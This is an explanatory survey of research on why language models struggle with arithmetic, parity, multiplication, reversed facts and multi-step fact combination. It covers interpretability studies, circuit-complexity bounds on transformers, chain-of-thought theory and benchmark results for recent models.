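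Llama 3.1 8B also uses these circles for questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it also represents the months in a circle and could have moved halfway round. The circles it uses for the addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12, which would suit months. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes the same work in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It places this shared addition mechanism in layer 18 and describes experiments in which shifting the positions on the circles changed the month that the model gave. The shifts were many times larger than any that occur naturally, so Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

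*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) reports that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons, the units that make up the second step of each layer, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get most answers right. Each of these neurons tends to follow a simple rule. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the two numbers, and the model answers 158 because many of them raise its score.

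All of these studies found that the networks work out several partial facts about the answer at the same time and then combine them, and none found the column-by-column method people use on paper. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, found that a few attention heads (the separate mixtures that a layer computes in parallel) copy the two numbers to the last position, and the second steps of the middle and later layers turn them into an answer.

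The two teams disagree about whether the result counts as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark see a single method, rotation, that applies to every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues see a collection of separate rules, and regard the circular features found in earlier research as just one part of a more complicated mechanism. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. Some of it probably comes from scale, because a neuron that responds whenever the total ends in 5 looks like an isolated rule when studied alone, but like part of a rotation when the whole layer is studied. Goodfire reports that the neurons in Llama's addition mechanism can be sorted by the circle they belong to, which favours the single-method view. But a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't fit neatly on any of the small circles.

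Errors might help settle the question, because a patchy collection of rules should fail on particular combinations of numbers. GPT-J made many errors, getting 19.5% of the sums below 100 wrong. However, both teams ran their replacement experiments only on problems the model had solved, so the results cover only how it produces right answers.

These findings suggest a possible source of close carry errors. Before writing each token of a long sum, a network has to determine whether the digits further to the right will produce a carry. A rough estimate is enough unless those digits add up to almost exactly the threshold for a carry, which is when the models make errors. This link is a conjecture, because the evidence about the networks comes from short sums and the evidence about close carries comes mostly from long ones.

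### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Multiplication became a standard example of what transformers can't do after *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied how they handle problems that require combining many simple steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reason in a network small enough to analyze in detail.

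Call the digits of the two numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$, counting from the units, which are $a_0$ and $b_0$. To find digit $k$ of the product, one adds up all the products of digits that belong in that column, together with the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}.$$

The last digit of this running sum $\hat{c}_k$ is digit $k$ of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, and the product is 408.

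Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of digits. The units digit of the answer depends on one of them, but the thousands digit depends on ten, because every lower column can affect the carry. A network that keeps the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ from one column to the next doesn't have to go back to the earlier products, since they affect later digits only through $\hat{c}_k$.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. They wrote all the numbers with the units first, so the model could produce the digits in the same order as a person does and didn't have to guess carries in advance. After ordinary training, it still got only about 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A twelve-layer network did no better.

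The model quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer, which depend on few products, and the highest, which one can often guess from the leading digits of the two numbers. It learned the third-lowest digit later and never learned the four in between. Next-token training rewards only better predictions of the answer's digits. A network that computes some of the products needed for a middle digit probably predicts that digit little better than one that computes none, so small steps toward the full calculation are barely rewarded. Bai and colleagues call this a *local optimum*, a state in which no small change improves the predictions even though a much better solution exists.

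They trained a network of the same size in two other ways and confirmed that a much better solution exists. One was *implicit chain of thought*, a method from earlier work. The training examples at first contain all the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these are 48 and 360, with their running total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remain. By then the network has to do internally what it used to write out. The network trained this way got 100% of new multiplication problems right.

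In the other method, which used no written steps, Bai and colleagues attached small extra outputs to the network during training and penalized it when these mispredicted the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ at each digit. This change alone raised the accuracy to 99%. The penalty trained the network to compute the running sums even before they improved its answers.

In the network trained with implicit chain of thought, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. When the network writes a digit, the second layer collects the products it needs from those positions. A probe could read the running sums from this network much more accurately than from the one with ordinary training. The successful network also represented digits on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, much like those Kantamneni and Tegmark had found in far larger models. The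 network with ordinary training, which failed, showed no such pattern.

Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and the models failed because ordinary training never found the solution. Which larger problems a fixed number of layers can handle is a separate, mathematical question.

It is less clear how far the explanation extends to other models. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters, whose accuracy levelled off at 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, as evidence that larger models get stuck too. But 95% is far better than 1%, which suggests that size or earlier training on other text helps a great deal. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis itself, arguing that the digits only seem far apart because transformers read numbers as a single line. If one arranges the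 products in a grid instead, each step needs only its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. That may well be right about multiplication, but a language model has to read numbers within ordinary text, where they do come in a line. Bai and colleagues also note that some recent commercial models solve multi-digit multiplications, possibly by passing the work to a tool.

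## What a transformer can compute before it writes anything

Two layers were enough for Bai and colleagues' model to multiply four-digit numbers, but a model's number of layers is fixed, while the sums and puzzles people give it can be any length. Computer scientists have studied the effects of this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, whose own limits they have known a good deal about since the 1980s. The resulting theorems don't explain why language models are bad at arithmetic, though some writers think they do.

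### Circuits of fixed depth

In this field, a *circuit* is a diagram of simple parts called gates, joined by wires that carry a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. Another version outputs 1 if at most $k$ are. Given the string 110011, a gate for "at least 3" outputs 1, because the string contains four 1s.

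The *depth* of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so the depth is roughly the time the computation takes if the number of gates is unlimited.

A circuit only accepts inputs of one length, so solving a problem for every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The class *TC0* contains the yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve with threshold gates if the depth stays the same for every $n$ and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. A simple program must also be able to generate the circuits, a condition called *uniformity*. Addition fits this definition if one treats each digit of the sum as a separate question.

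*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies within TC0. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each intermediate number in about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the input. This is just enough to identify any position in the input, or about 20 bits for a million tokens.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and describe how the proofs usually work. One builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins the circuits together. Averaging over the whole text requires threshold gates but still takes only a fixed depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed depth, and a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total. Merrill and Sabharwal think this limit comes from handling all positions in parallel, which also makes it practical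 to train transformers on huge amounts of text.

### Following five objects through a list of swaps

Which problems lie outside TC0? The standard example is keeping track of five objects while someone swaps them around. Here is a short instance:

| Places swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 2 and 3 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 5 | A C E D B |

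The order of the swaps matters. If the first two swaps were made in the opposite order, the final row would be B C A D E. With two objects, the final row depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for five.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the general version of this problem is as hard as any in a class called *NC1*, in which circuit depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$ but each gate has only two inputs. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) use this result to conclude that no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Most experts believe they are, but no one has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, no one has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

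The bound is also less restrictive in practice than it may sound. One can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then repeat the process on the results. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds. A network with dozens of layers probably has enough to do this. The theorem implies that any given network will fail on a long enough list, but it doesn't specify the length. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their results hold only for large enough inputs.

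### Finding a grandparent with one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved an explicit bound that doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Suppose a prompt names the father of each of $n$ people, names the father of each of those fathers, and then asks for John's grandfather. If $g$ is the first list and $f$ is the second, the answer is $f(g(\text{John}))$, so finding it requires *composing* the two functions.

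Take a single attention layer with $H$ heads, each of which outputs $d$ numbers stored in $p$ bits. Peng and colleagues show that it cannot answer every such question correctly if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

Let $R = n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p$ be the shortfall. Averaged over all possible lists and questions, the layer is then wrong with a probability of at least

$$\frac{R}{3n\log_2 n}.$$

The proof compares the number of bits needed to specify the second list with the number a layer can get from it. If each of $n$ people in the second list can have any of $n$ fathers, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to specify one. Each head takes a weighted average over the text. The second list contributes $d$ numbers to this average, plus one number for its share of the total weight, which makes $(d+1)p$ bits per head. While the layer is computing these numbers, the position that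 holds "John" does not yet contain the identity of John's father, so the layer can't select the one entry it needs and has to use a summary of the whole list. If the summary has too few bits, two different lists will produce the same summary, and the layer will give the same answer for both when the answers should differ.

For example, a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 198,144 bits. The theorem then applies only if there are more than about 14,000 people. With 28,000 people, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 17%. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds one third, however many people there are.

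The theorem concerns a single layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument breaks down for several. With two layers, the first can retrieve the name of John's father and the second can use it to look up the grandfather. They also remark that the proof depends little on composition. The same reasoning applies to a simple question such as where Einstein was born, if the model has to compute the answer at the last token of the prompt. In effect, the theorem limits how much of a long list one layer can summarize before it has identified the relevant entry.

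*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the result to networks with $L$ layers by using a longer chain of $L$ functions. Peng told Quanta Magazine that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that the problems become hard again if they are scaled up too. These results don't prevent a commercial model from finding a grandfather in an ordinary family tree. Experiments are needed to determine whether models reliably combine two facts in practice.

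### Why these bounds don't explain bad arithmetic

The TC0 bound can't explain failures at addition, multiplication or *parity* (deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s), because all three lie within TC0. A Quanta Magazine article nonetheless presents GPT-4's multiplication scores together with the theorems on composition, and concludes that mathematical boundaries constrain what language models can do. It reports that in early 2023 GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones.

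A threshold circuit with three levels can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. For each odd number $k$, one threshold gate outputs 1 if the string has at least $k$ 1s, and another outputs 1 if it has at most $k$. An AND gate joins the two, so it outputs 1 if there are exactly $k$ 1s. An OR gate then combines the results for all odd $k$. A string of 8,000 bits needs a thousand times as many threshold gates as a string of eight, but still only three levels.

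Addition doesn't even need threshold gates. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A circuit can check these conditions for every column at once, without working from right to left.

Multiplication is harder than addition because it involves counting. For example, 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, whose middle digit is 3, the number of 1s in 1011. (Numbers with ten or more 1s need zeros inserted between the digits to prevent carries.) Threshold circuits of fixed depth can count, and *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists multiplication among the problems in TC0.

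Some of the confusion comes from the research itself. Peng and colleagues have a second theorem, which shows that, under standard conjectures, transformers with any fixed number of layers can't solve *circuit evaluation*, where the input describes a circuit and the task is to work out its output. They suggest that this goes a long way towards explaining the poor results on multiplication, because multiplying two numbers is an example of evaluating a circuit. But a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Evaluating arbitrary circuits is believed to be outside TC0, whereas multiplication always uses the same kind of circuit, which can be very shallow.

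A transformer can't necessarily solve every problem in TC0, since the theorem only sets an upper limit. There is more direct evidence that transformers can do these three tasks. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reports that Chiang and Cholak designed a transformer by hand in 2022 that computes parity, but that they couldn't get training to find the same solution. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network learned to multiply four-digit numbers once they changed the training. Quanta Magazine describes a transformer that Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave extra information about the position of each digit. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information.

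Limited numerical precision makes the theoretical limits tighter. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a transformer with this restriction can't spread its attention evenly over longer and longer inputs, and that its power falls from TC0 to *AC0*, which is TC0 without the threshold gates. Addition is in AC0, but parity, *majority* (deciding whether more than half the bits are 1) and multiplication are not. Multiplication is excluded because it can be used to count the 1s in a string.

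So low precision could cause failures at counting and multiplication on very long inputs, but it poorly explains failures on short ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on majority, which lies outside AC0, using strings of 8 to 32 bits. Some of them still solved it at 256 bits, a far longer input than a four-digit multiplication.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested how well seven such theories predict what transformers do in practice. They gave five large language models 17 tasks with reasoning turned off. Classifying tasks by whether they lie in TC0 predicted the results correctly for only four of them. Nearly all the wrong predictions were for tasks that TC0 allows but the models failed. For small transformers trained separately on each task, the predictions were right for 10 of 19 tasks. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than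 predictions that it is easy, because a proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the clearest case of a task that a transformer can do but has trouble learning. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on strings of eight bits. Only 256 such strings exist, but after training on 65,536 examples, the networks got just 50% to 59% of those same examples right, which is little better than guessing.

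Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on every bit. They use a measure called *average sensitivity*. For a string $x$ of length $n$, count the bits that would change the answer $f(x)$ if one flipped them, then average this count over all $2^n$ strings:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \left|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\right|,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is $n$. For majority it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because a single bit matters only when the vote is very close. A function that just copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

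Attention takes averages, and changing one token among $n$ usually changes an average by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to turn each of these tiny changes into the opposite answer. It can do so with *layer normalization*, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size and can greatly magnify small differences. But this also magnifies the effect of small changes to the network's weights.

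Hahn and Rofin prove that the two effects go together. Suppose a network computes $f$ with outputs of 1 and −1, and one changes all its weights slightly in a random direction. However small the change, on long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about

$$\frac{as_n(f)}{n},$$

minus a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. For parity this equals 1, which is what one would see if every output moved to 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority it falls towards zero as the strings get longer.

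A network that computes parity is therefore surrounded by networks that compute it badly. Training changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error a little, so little guides it towards such an isolated solution. The theorem describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, so this account of training is plausible but not proved. But Hahn and Rofin's experiments support it. In 39 successful training runs on 25-bit strings, the average error fell suddenly, just as the network became much more sensitive to small changes in its weights.

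Those runs also show that training can find a solution. Hahn and Rofin succeeded with 25 bits, while Altabaa and colleagues failed with eight. This might be because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed, or because their networks let every position attend to every other, while Altabaa and colleagues' networks, like chatbots, could only attend to earlier positions. Altabaa and colleagues' networks did learn the parity of two or three fixed positions hidden in a longer string. The theory predicts this, because flipping any of the other bits doesn't change the answer.

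Multiplication has the same problem as parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* finds that the sensitivity of multiplication also grows in proportion to the length of the input. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the digits their network never learned were the middle digits of the product, which depend on the most digits of the two numbers.

Sensitivity is a weaker explanation for the trouble with addition. Carries seldom pass through several columns in a row, so changing a digit rarely affects anything far to its left. The average sensitivity of each digit of the total stays low however long the numbers are. Yet Altabaa and colleagues' networks learned addition only for short numbers. Their accuracy improved with more training data and varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, which again suggests a problem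 with learning. One possible reason is that long chains of carries are so rare in random sums that a network can do well in training without learning to handle them.

### What written steps add

The results so far concern a single forward pass, but a chain of thought spreads the work over many. To track the five objects, the model can write down the whole row after each swap. Each pass then needs to handle only one swap, and the total depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

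Feng and colleagues gave an early proof in 2023 that this makes a difference, using a modular arithmetic problem that a transformer can solve with a chain of thought and probably can't solve without one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the gain depends on the number of written steps. They compared transformers with a *Turing machine*, a standard mathematical model of a computer. A transformer can do whatever this machine can do in $t$ steps by writing about $t$ steps, as long as $t$ is at least about $n$. Conversely, the machine needs roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps to reproduce the work of a transformer that writes $t$ steps.

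| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Parity |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems a computer can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory | No problem is known for which these steps help |
| About $n$ | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and some others | Following five objects through $n$ swaps |
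| About $n^2$ | Some problems that need more memory | Finding out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving a system of linear equations |

The positive results depend on idealizations, including attention that is split exactly equally among the best-matching positions and a small change to layer normalization. The last row also includes problems that take an enormous number of steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that running a large transformer that many times would be practical.

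*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through circuits. A transformer that writes $T$ steps can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing down the output of one gate at a time. Later passes can read each value directly from the text, however deep in the circuit it was. This works even if the transformer stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits. In one experiment, on a composition task with answers from 1 to 5, models without written steps were right about 20% of the time, which is no better than chance.

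Written steps also make parity easier to learn. If the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit, however long the string is. When they trained transformers this way on strings of up to about 300 bits, the solutions were no longer fragile.

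A model that reasons before it answers is therefore not bound by the limits of one forward pass. This matters for claims about agents, including a theorem by Sikka and Sikka that starts from the limited computation in each pass. But a short explanation won't always be enough. Peng and colleagues prove that, for a long enough chain of compositions, a single layer needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ written steps.

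These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Haotian Ye, who worked on the 2023 proof with Feng, told Quanta Magazine that the proof doesn't imply real models will solve such problems, because that depends on how developers train them. The theorems also assume that the model gets every step right. A model that wrote each row correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

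Altabaa and colleagues found that, without reasoning, the five language models reliably solved only two simple kinds of task, such as checking whether a list contains a particular link. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, solved most of the tasks at every length up to 128. Adding two binary numbers was one of the exceptions, even though it takes only one short written step per column and, in theory, a transformer can do it without written steps.

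## Facts that models know but do not combine or reverse

Models miss even questions whose answers follow directly from facts they can already state. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name him.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't produce A when a question mentions only B. Describing the reversed fact as "B is A" is shorthand, because swapping the two ends of a true sentence can make it false. All whales are mammals, for example, but not all mammals are whales. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a reversal by the inverse relation, so that "X is Y's mother" becomes "Y is X's child".

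Berglund and colleagues invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that a model could know about them only from fine-tuning. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, reworded each one 30 times without changing the order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. In a separate test without fine-tuning, they put the statement in the prompt and asked for the reverse. The largest GPT-3 model scored as follows:

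| Order of the statement | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse question, statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

(The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match. This is harder to achieve for a description than for a name.)

A model could score zero and still have learned something if the right name had become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked for this in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. Given the description, none assigned the right name a detectably higher probability than a random name. Adding more facts and rewordings to the training data didn't help. The data also included other invented people whose facts appeared in both orders, but the models did not learn from these examples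 to reverse the remaining facts.

The test on real people used 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named their parents correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It then named the child of each of these parents 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. The second figure covers only pairs GPT-4 had got right in the other direction, so the gap is larger than the two percentages suggest. GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, which could explain some of the failures, but Llama-1 models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text these models were trained on, so the experiment with invented people is the stronger evidence.

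The likely cause is the direction of next-token training. When the text reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", training makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest, only as a sketch, that such a step may add information about the description to the network's representation of the name, but need not add information about the name to its representation of the description. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the reverse order, and this was also true of translation from English to Mandarin.

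The models scored perfectly when the statement was in the prompt, so they could make the inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also concludes that the problem is the order of the training text rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. When its models were trained on both orders, their accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

Training that helps a model reverse a fact may work by teaching it two facts instead of one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods helped with reversal only if the hidden words included the name that the reverse question asks for. Even then, the networks seemed to store the two directions separately. This hardly matters for famous facts, because the training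 text usually contains both orders, but obscure facts may appear in only one.

A chain of thought presumably helps less here than with arithmetic, since a model can't write down a name it fails to recall. It could list actors and recall each one's mother, but a web search would be easier. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment.

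### Two look-ups in one forward pass

Answering "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon sang the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call Lennon the *bridge entity* because he links the two facts. A model that writes out its steps can write "John Lennon" and then look up his wife. If it answers immediately, it has to do both look-ups in one forward pass, which a network with several layers can do in principle.

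In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how models answer such questions. The early layers identify the bridge entity, and the later layers then look for the answer. They may not find it if the network stores the fact about Lennon's wife mainly in its early layers, because the computation has already passed those layers and can't return to them.

More layers do not necessarily solve this problem. Mor Geva, who worked on the study, and her group found that bigger models still tend to use the first half of their layers to retrieve the first fact. Geva told Communications of the ACM, in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, that nothing in training pushes a model to retrieve it in fewer layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests that this account is too simple, because recall also builds up from token to token as the model processes the question.

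A correct answer doesn't prove that the model did two look-ups. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because her name and that country often occur together. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

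In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", which always appeared in separate documents. For 450 such pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts. The models could recall each of these facts and did well on the combined questions with a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance.

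Storing facts in the wrong layers can't fully explain this result. If training placed facts in layers at random, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so the models should have answered about half the questions correctly. Llama 3 also failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the higher layers on the second.

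Llama 3 did better in three other conditions. It could answer some of the questions when both facts came from the same training document or were both in the prompt, but in the same-document condition it may have learned to associate Russ with Showing directly. The third condition is better evidence that the model can combine facts, because it paired an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, the model had to name the creator of Scala. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps. No shortcut could have helped, so language models can combine separately learned facts in one forward pass, though unreliably.

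### Why new facts are hard to use

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity has to serve two incompatible purposes. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output, but the second look-up needs Hay as an input. An internal representation that works for one may not work for the other.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a single-author preprint, supports this idea. Shi taught three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters altered facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-step questions, such as who was the head of state of that person's country. The models stated the new facts correctly at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. With their original knowledge, they had answered about half of the equivalent questions correctly.

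In most cases, the network's internal representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old country than to the new one. Shi replaced the numbers at that position with those the unedited model computes when it reads the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In one model, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how the facts had been taught. A similar replacement in an unedited model did not help in the late layers, which agrees with Biran and colleagues' finding that the bridge can arrive too late. When Shi trained that model to represent new facts in this form from the start, it combined them correctly 71% of the time, compared with 54% for facts it already knew.

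In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to the later layers instead. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The networks learned to answer a new two-step question if its second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training. Otherwise, their accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained.

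The reason seems to be that the lower layers look up the answer to a question about a single fact, so the upper layers only have to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues then made the network run the same four layers twice, so that the second look-up could use whatever the first had used. This version could answer every type of two-step question.

Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always solve the problem. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, and three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time, and most models did little better. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but mostly lost this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had only been pre-trained,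 on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple examples of such reasoning early in pre-training. Allen-Zhu's results and Balesni and colleagues' better results for Llama 3 together suggest that the skill depends heavily on training.

### Is the limit shrinking?

Around the start of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He built questions from real facts that are unlikely to occur together. One question was which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

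| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on questions that combined four facts. The trend isn't perfectly regular, as Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, so missing knowledge can't explain its errors. When allowed to reason, it answered 96.8% of the combined questions correctly.

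The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the effect of *filler tokens*. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The network runs its layers at each extra position, so it can do more computation in parallel without adding layers. Because the text is fixed, the model can't use it to write down the bridge entity.

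Gemini's figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked a response wrong if it came with any reasoning. He estimates the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the results at a little under 10%.

He also settled a forecast Leo Gao made in January 2023, that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao had posted two test questions on the prediction site Manifold. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The other asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens, whereas Opus 4 and Opus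 4.5 never did in 128 attempts. The network can look up both facts in the first question at the same time and add them, but in the second it has to finish the sum before it can look up the element.

Models have become much better at combining facts since GPT-4, but without written steps, the best of these models still missed two in five of the two-fact questions. Reasoning removes most of these errors when the question makes clear that there are facts to combine. It may help less when a model has to connect two related facts without such a cue, but none of these tests measures that.

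### When a valid conclusion is false

Models can also go wrong when the prompt contains all the necessary statements. A *syllogism* draws a conclusion from two statements, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both statements are. "All fish can sing, and all trout are fish, so all trout can sing" is valid, even though its conclusion is false. "All trout are animals, and some animals live in rivers, so some trout live in rivers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the animals that live in rivers might all be otters.

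People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that compared people with language models on several kinds of reasoning problem, including syllogisms. Both people and models did better when the logically correct answer agreed with the facts.

This is evidence against the claim that only machines make such errors. If many adults reject the argument about singing trout, a model that rejects it hasn't made an elementary failure as defined here, because that requires a question most adults would get right. An error that people also make can't by itself show that a system is incapable of reasoning, unless we would say the same of people.

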